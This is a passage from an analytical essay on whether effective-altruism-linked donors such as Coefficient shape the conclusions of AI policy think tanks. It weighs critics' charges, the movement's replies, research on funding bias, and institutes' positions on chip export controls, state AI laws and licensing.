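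The AI researcher Goertzel (2026) makes a similar argument about the resignation in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*. He argues that Coxon belonged to an organised movement before joining OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the movement's media strategists helped him time his exit. Goertzel concedes that Coxon's fears seem heartfelt. If Goertzel is right, journalists should have reported Coxon's background, but the story has little to do with what think tanks publish.

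The largest figures come from the Bull Moose Project, an advocacy group. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a blog post that quotes the New York Post's coverage, reports the group's claim that a network centred on Coefficient has already spent $5.9 billion, with $37.8 billion more in public pledges. The first figure is far too high for AI policy alone. Smith put Coefficient's total giving, for all causes since it began, at $7 billion. Available estimates put its AI giving up to the end of 2026 at perhaps $2 billion, most of it recent and much of it for technical research. The $5.9 billion therefore probably includes a great deal of money for malaria nets, vaccines and farm animal welfare.

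Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine* also alleges that fellowships paid for by Coefficient have "embedded EA-aligned personnel" in Senate offices, the Department of War and other agencies. Horizon's own publications confirm that it has placed fellows in Congress and in agencies. But "EA-aligned" is a claim about what those people believe, and who pays them doesn't prove it. The opposing camp also has funders with a stake in AI policy. The New York Post quoted Nathan Leamer of Build American AI as saying that the "doomers" had "zero regard for the consequences". His group belongs to the political operation that Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president have financed to oppose state AI laws.

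### How the movement and its defenders replied

The movement's leaders mostly defended effective altruism as a whole and said little about think tanks. Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism and was an Anthropic trustee until January 2026, said the movement's ideas were "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes", according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). He added that AI safety now gets the most emphasis, but that global health had received much more money for many years. Sjir Hoeijmakers of Giving What We Can thought it good that the movement has no leader or spokesperson, even if "sometimes the story doesn't get told".

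The movement's lack of a leader is a fair answer to the claim that it has a command structure. It does less to address concerns about funding, because most of a leaderless movement's policy institutes can still depend on one donor.

Peter Singer, the philosopher whose ideas helped launch the movement, responded in his newsletter with *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*, credited to Jamil (2026). The piece cited $1.4 billion for charities that should save more than 340,000 lives. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, complained that people were judging the movement by its loudest minority, and wrote that many members, even in AI safety, don't expect AI to kill everyone. Anthropic's founders instead denied belonging to the movement. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that "I don't identify with that terminology", although she is married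 to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy.

Others thought the campaign had little to do with effective altruism. Forlini reports that opponents of regulation were attacking the movement to discredit a much wider anxiety about AI before that anxiety led to laws. If so, the campaign had not worked by late September. A Politico poll found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the attacks started. One poll can't show that the attacks backfired, since the break-ins and the executives' own warnings were in the news at the same time.

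The poll makes Sacks's original theory harder to believe. Donors can pay for conferences, fellowships and newspaper articles, but they probably couldn't shape the opinion of nearly two-thirds of the country that way, especially when the people who build AI were issuing the same warnings. EA money may still have helped put the subject on the agenda years earlier. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher who attended an EA conference in October, told AFP that without the movement's pioneers nobody would take the issue very seriously today. Brandes admires the movement, but his account of its influence is close to the one Sacks gives in anger.

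### Criticism from the left and from people worried about AI

Writers on the left disliked effective altruism well before Trump's officials did, and some were irritated to find themselves on the same side. *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?* (Futrelle, 2026), published in The Nation, argues that the movement's excesses were far worse than the "doomerism" Trump complained of. Gyauch-Lewis sees it as a creed that lets Silicon Valley's rich justify keeping their wealth and power. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and fears what the movement will do with the money from the company's stock market listing.

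A more practical objection is that the network draws attention from present harms. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) make this case for AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies how automated systems affect people. Their paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, also takes long-term risks seriously, but argues that talk of superintelligence weakens AI governance by distracting from who is accountable for systems already in use. In Washington, the objection concerns how aides and officials spend their limited time. If most of the AI specialists available to a Senate office have trained with money from donors worried about catastrophe, biased hiring software may get less attention, even if nobody intends it. But the total attention paid to AI policy isn't fixed, and the same worries have brought many people into the field who would otherwise have worked on something else.

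Hauser (2026), in *Taking AI Safety Seriously*, criticises the movement for timidity. Hauser runs the Revolving Door Project, which scrutinises executive branch appointments. He compares the threat that AI safety advocates describe to an invasion or a cancer, and argues that people who really believed in it would accept solutions with unwelcome side effects. His complaint is the opposite of Sacks's, and the institutes' output gives it some support. Much of what IAPS and GovAI publish is about monitoring, chip tracking and military adoption, which are modest measures if extinction is a real possibility. An institute might reply that only modest measures get enacted.

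Williams, who thinks the movement is too tied to AI companies to stop them, also believes it has become too open to handing the future over to AI, a charge missing from the conservative reports. He wants "humanists" to lead instead. Both he and Crozier start from the ties to Anthropic, but Crozier suspects that the ties produce too much alarm about AI, while Williams suspects too little resistance. They can't both be right about the direction of the effect, which is a reason not to infer an institute's position from its connections.

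Another charge is that effective altruism mostly funds itself. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) counts about $840 million in Coefficient grants for 2025, of which nearly $490 million (58%) went to long-term and existential risks, overwhelmingly AI safety, and about $150 million (18%) went to global health and development. The article argues that this allocation breaks the movement's own rules, because nobody has a technical road map to safe AI and because a field that includes Anthropic is far from neglected.

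The figures seem to contradict Robinson's remark about global health. He may still be right about the movement as a whole over many years, since other donors give heavily through GiveWell, but at its largest funder, spending on AI had clearly overtaken spending on health by 2025. The argument about neglect is weaker, because investors put money into Anthropic to sell AI models, and none of that money pays anyone outside the company to study whether a rule for such models would work.

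The "funds itself" charge fits IAPS and the first Horizon cohort, which both came out of EA-linked organisations, but it does not fit CNAS or RAND well, because they are older than effective altruism and mostly employ people with no known connection to it.

### Three claims about what funders do

Critics use the word "influence" for at least three different things, and each needs its own evidence.

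The most serious claim is that funders dictate conclusions. Strong evidence for it would be a draft with the funder's changes on it, a contract that lets the funder block publication, or a grant that ended soon after an unwelcome finding. A researcher reversing a published position just after the first payment would be weaker evidence. Congressional inquiries, a freedom of information request and several newspaper investigations have found no such evidence about EA-linked funders. A few cases count against the claim. While Open Philanthropy was funding them, RAND published an experiment that undercut its own warnings about AI and biological weapons, and CSET's researchers found that talent mattered more than computing power. But outsiders can't see emails and drafts, so the lack of evidence counts for less.

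It is much easier to show that funders choose people who already agree with them. The evidence would be what recipients wrote before they were funded, along with the views of rejected applicants. Open Philanthropy backed CSET partly because Jason Matheny shared its interests, and both Matheny at RAND and Paul Scharre at CNAS were warning about dangers from AI before their institutes got its money for AI work. Almost no rejected applicants are publicly known, apart from PauseAI US, whose director has complained in public. Without a list of them, nobody can tell whether Coefficient rejects applicants for their views or for weak proposals.

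This kind of selection is not dishonest, and donors of every persuasion practise it, but it can still mislead an audience. Suppose a congressional aide hears the same recommendation from five institutes and treats it as five independent judgements. If one funder picked all five partly because they agreed, the aide will be too confident in the recommendation.

The claim that funders decide which subjects get studied has the best support. Evidence for it would include a rise in work on the funder's subject after a grant, and other subjects that shrank or never started. CNAS could spend its two largest grants only on AI policy, Matheny used gifts to start work at RAND that no government client had ordered, and IAPS exists because donors wanted its subject studied. In these cases the funders said what they were paying for, so the claim takes little investigation to establish. It is harder to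 tell what work the money displaced, because there is no record of the papers an analyst would otherwise have written on a subject such as algorithmic discrimination.

### What research on funding has found

In *No such thing as a free donation?* (2022), Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas studied a close parallel, the funding of leading foreign policy think tanks that write about nuclear weapons. Many of the think tanks took money from governments or companies with a stake in nuclear weapons. Interviews with grant managers and current and former analysts suggested that funding limited analysts' intellectual freedom, often because people censored themselves without any instruction from a donor.

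Such self-censorship would leave no email for an investigator to find, so the lack of such emails in the EA cases doesn't rule it out. The study applies best to institutes that could not survive without their funder, which means IAPS today and CSET in its early years. An analyst at CNAS is freer to displease Coefficient, though perhaps less free to displease the Pentagon. The parallel is weaker on motive, because an arms manufacturer wants to sell its products, while Coefficient mainly wants to be right about a risk. That could make Coefficient more tolerant of unwelcome findings, or less tolerant if its staff are very sure of themselves. Interviews can establish that self-censorship happens, but not how often, and people with a grievance may be more willing to talk.

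Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), a study of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. They counted how many interviewees named each channel of industry influence:

| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy | 13 |
| Influence over academics | 10 |
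| Managing information | 9 |
| Status and cultural prestige | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Agenda-setting ranked first here too, which fits the pattern in the EA-linked cases. But the counts reflect what seventeen experts perceived, and a group that small can't represent a field. The study also covers companies, not philanthropies. Its interviewees mostly feared that capture would lead to weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that stressed some goals at the expense of others. Sacks, by contrast, uses "regulatory capture" to mean a plot to impose too much regulation. Of the experts' fears, only the overemphasis on certain goals applies readily to donors who care most about catastrophe.

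In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues analysed the AI safety community's online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They concluded that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism and existential risk had merged into one community, in which recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. This helps to explain how people can reach similar conclusions before any of them applies for a grant. Someone who gets career advice from 80,000 Hours, enters a forecasting contest and then joins an institute has absorbed the community's assumptions along the way. The study did not compare think tank papers by funder, so it is relevant to selection and shared assumptions, but hardly at all to whether funders dictate findings.

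Medicine has far better data on how funding affects findings, because thousands of trials test comparable questions. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, pooled 75 papers comparing drug and device studies by funder. Company-sponsored studies were 34% more likely to reach conclusions favourable to the product, and standard checks of the methods' quality did not account for the difference. *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (2018), by Alice Fabbri and colleagues, reviewed 36 studies of how sponsors affect the choice of subject and found that companies steered research towards products they could sell.

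These reviews show that funding can shift conclusions without visible misconduct, for example through the choice of what to compare a drug with. The effect could be larger in think tanks, because a policy paper leaves more room for such choices than a trial does, or smaller where the donor has no product to sell. Nobody appears to have done a comparable count for AI policy papers, although the material is public. Researchers could have people score the recommendations in every paper on chip controls since 2019 without seeing the authors' names or funders, then compare the scores by funding source.

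### Positions on chips, state laws and licensing

A rough version of that comparison is possible for three policies on which institutes have taken clear positions. Most think tanks leave recommendations to their researchers, so the comparison uses researchers' published views rather than official positions.

Institutes with EA-linked money strongly favour export controls on chips. Erich Grunewald of IAPS and Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress wrote *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) for CNAS, so the paper links three institutes that Coefficient supports. This is better evidence of cooperation than most of what the September reports contained, and the institutes disclosed it on the cover. But Gregory Allen of CSIS, which gets little or nothing from Coefficient, also argued for better enforcement in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future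 of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025). The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank supported by many technology companies, has warned that overly strict controls reduce American chipmakers' sales and encourage Chinese rivals.

**Federal preemption of state AI laws.** In 2025 Congress considered a moratorium that would have stopped states from regulating AI. Three CSET researchers opposed it in *The Hill*, as did Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute in testimony to a House subcommittee that May. AI Now concentrates on the power of large technology companies and on present harms, and has no known EA-linked funding. The idea of a moratorium owed much to Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute, who proposed one in *Getting AI Policy Right Through a Learning Period Moratorium* (2024). The Abundance Institute, which Google and OpenAI have supported, also favoured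 it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure from a budget bill.

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung of GovAI and colleagues, including co-authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, discussed licences for the most advanced models. The same year, RAND's Jeff Alstott proposed giving independent reviewers the power to hold back unsafe models. AI Now started from quite different premises, but its *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) explored a similar idea, approval before release, as with medicines. Altman had suggested licensing to the Senate in May 2023, while Thierer opposed it.

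| Policy | Support where EA-linked money is substantial | Support where it is small or unknown | Opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Researchers at CNAS, IAPS and the Institute for Progress | Allen at CSIS | ITIF |
| Leaving states free to regulate | Researchers at CSET | AI Now | R Street, Abundance Institute |
| Licences or approval before release | GovAI, Alstott at RAND | AI Now | R Street |

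Each of the three policies has supporters without notable EA money, so a position on any of them is a poor guide to who paid for the work. The opponents' column is more informative because no institute with substantial EA-linked funding appears in it. Researchers at such institutes who argue against chip controls are also hard to find. The funder could produce this uniformity by selecting people who agree or by punishing dissent, and the table can't distinguish between the two explanations. The sample is a handful of institutes with outspoken researchers, so a wider search might find exceptions.

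Funding and opinion also match on the other side of the debate. ITIF and the Abundance Institute both have support from companies that would gain from looser rules. If the pattern in the table is evidence that Coefficient buys conclusions, it is equally evidence that Google and OpenAI do.

The timing of the institutes' proposals offers slightly more evidence on whether funding shapes findings. Licensing was a common proposal among EA-linked institutes in 2023, but by 2025 IAPS was publishing on chip tracking, access to hacking tools and the monitoring of models' reasoning. Coefficient had not become less worried about AI, and its AI budget had grown, but a new administration hostile to regulation had taken office. The institutes seem to have adjusted to the politicians they wanted to persuade at least as readily as to their donor.

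The claim that Coefficient dictates conclusions would face a clearer test if an institute that depends on its money disagreed with it on an issue it cares about, for example by supporting preemption or opposing chip controls. If Coefficient then renewed the grant on the usual terms, the claim would be much weaker. If the institute lost the grant, critics would have their first good example of what they allege.
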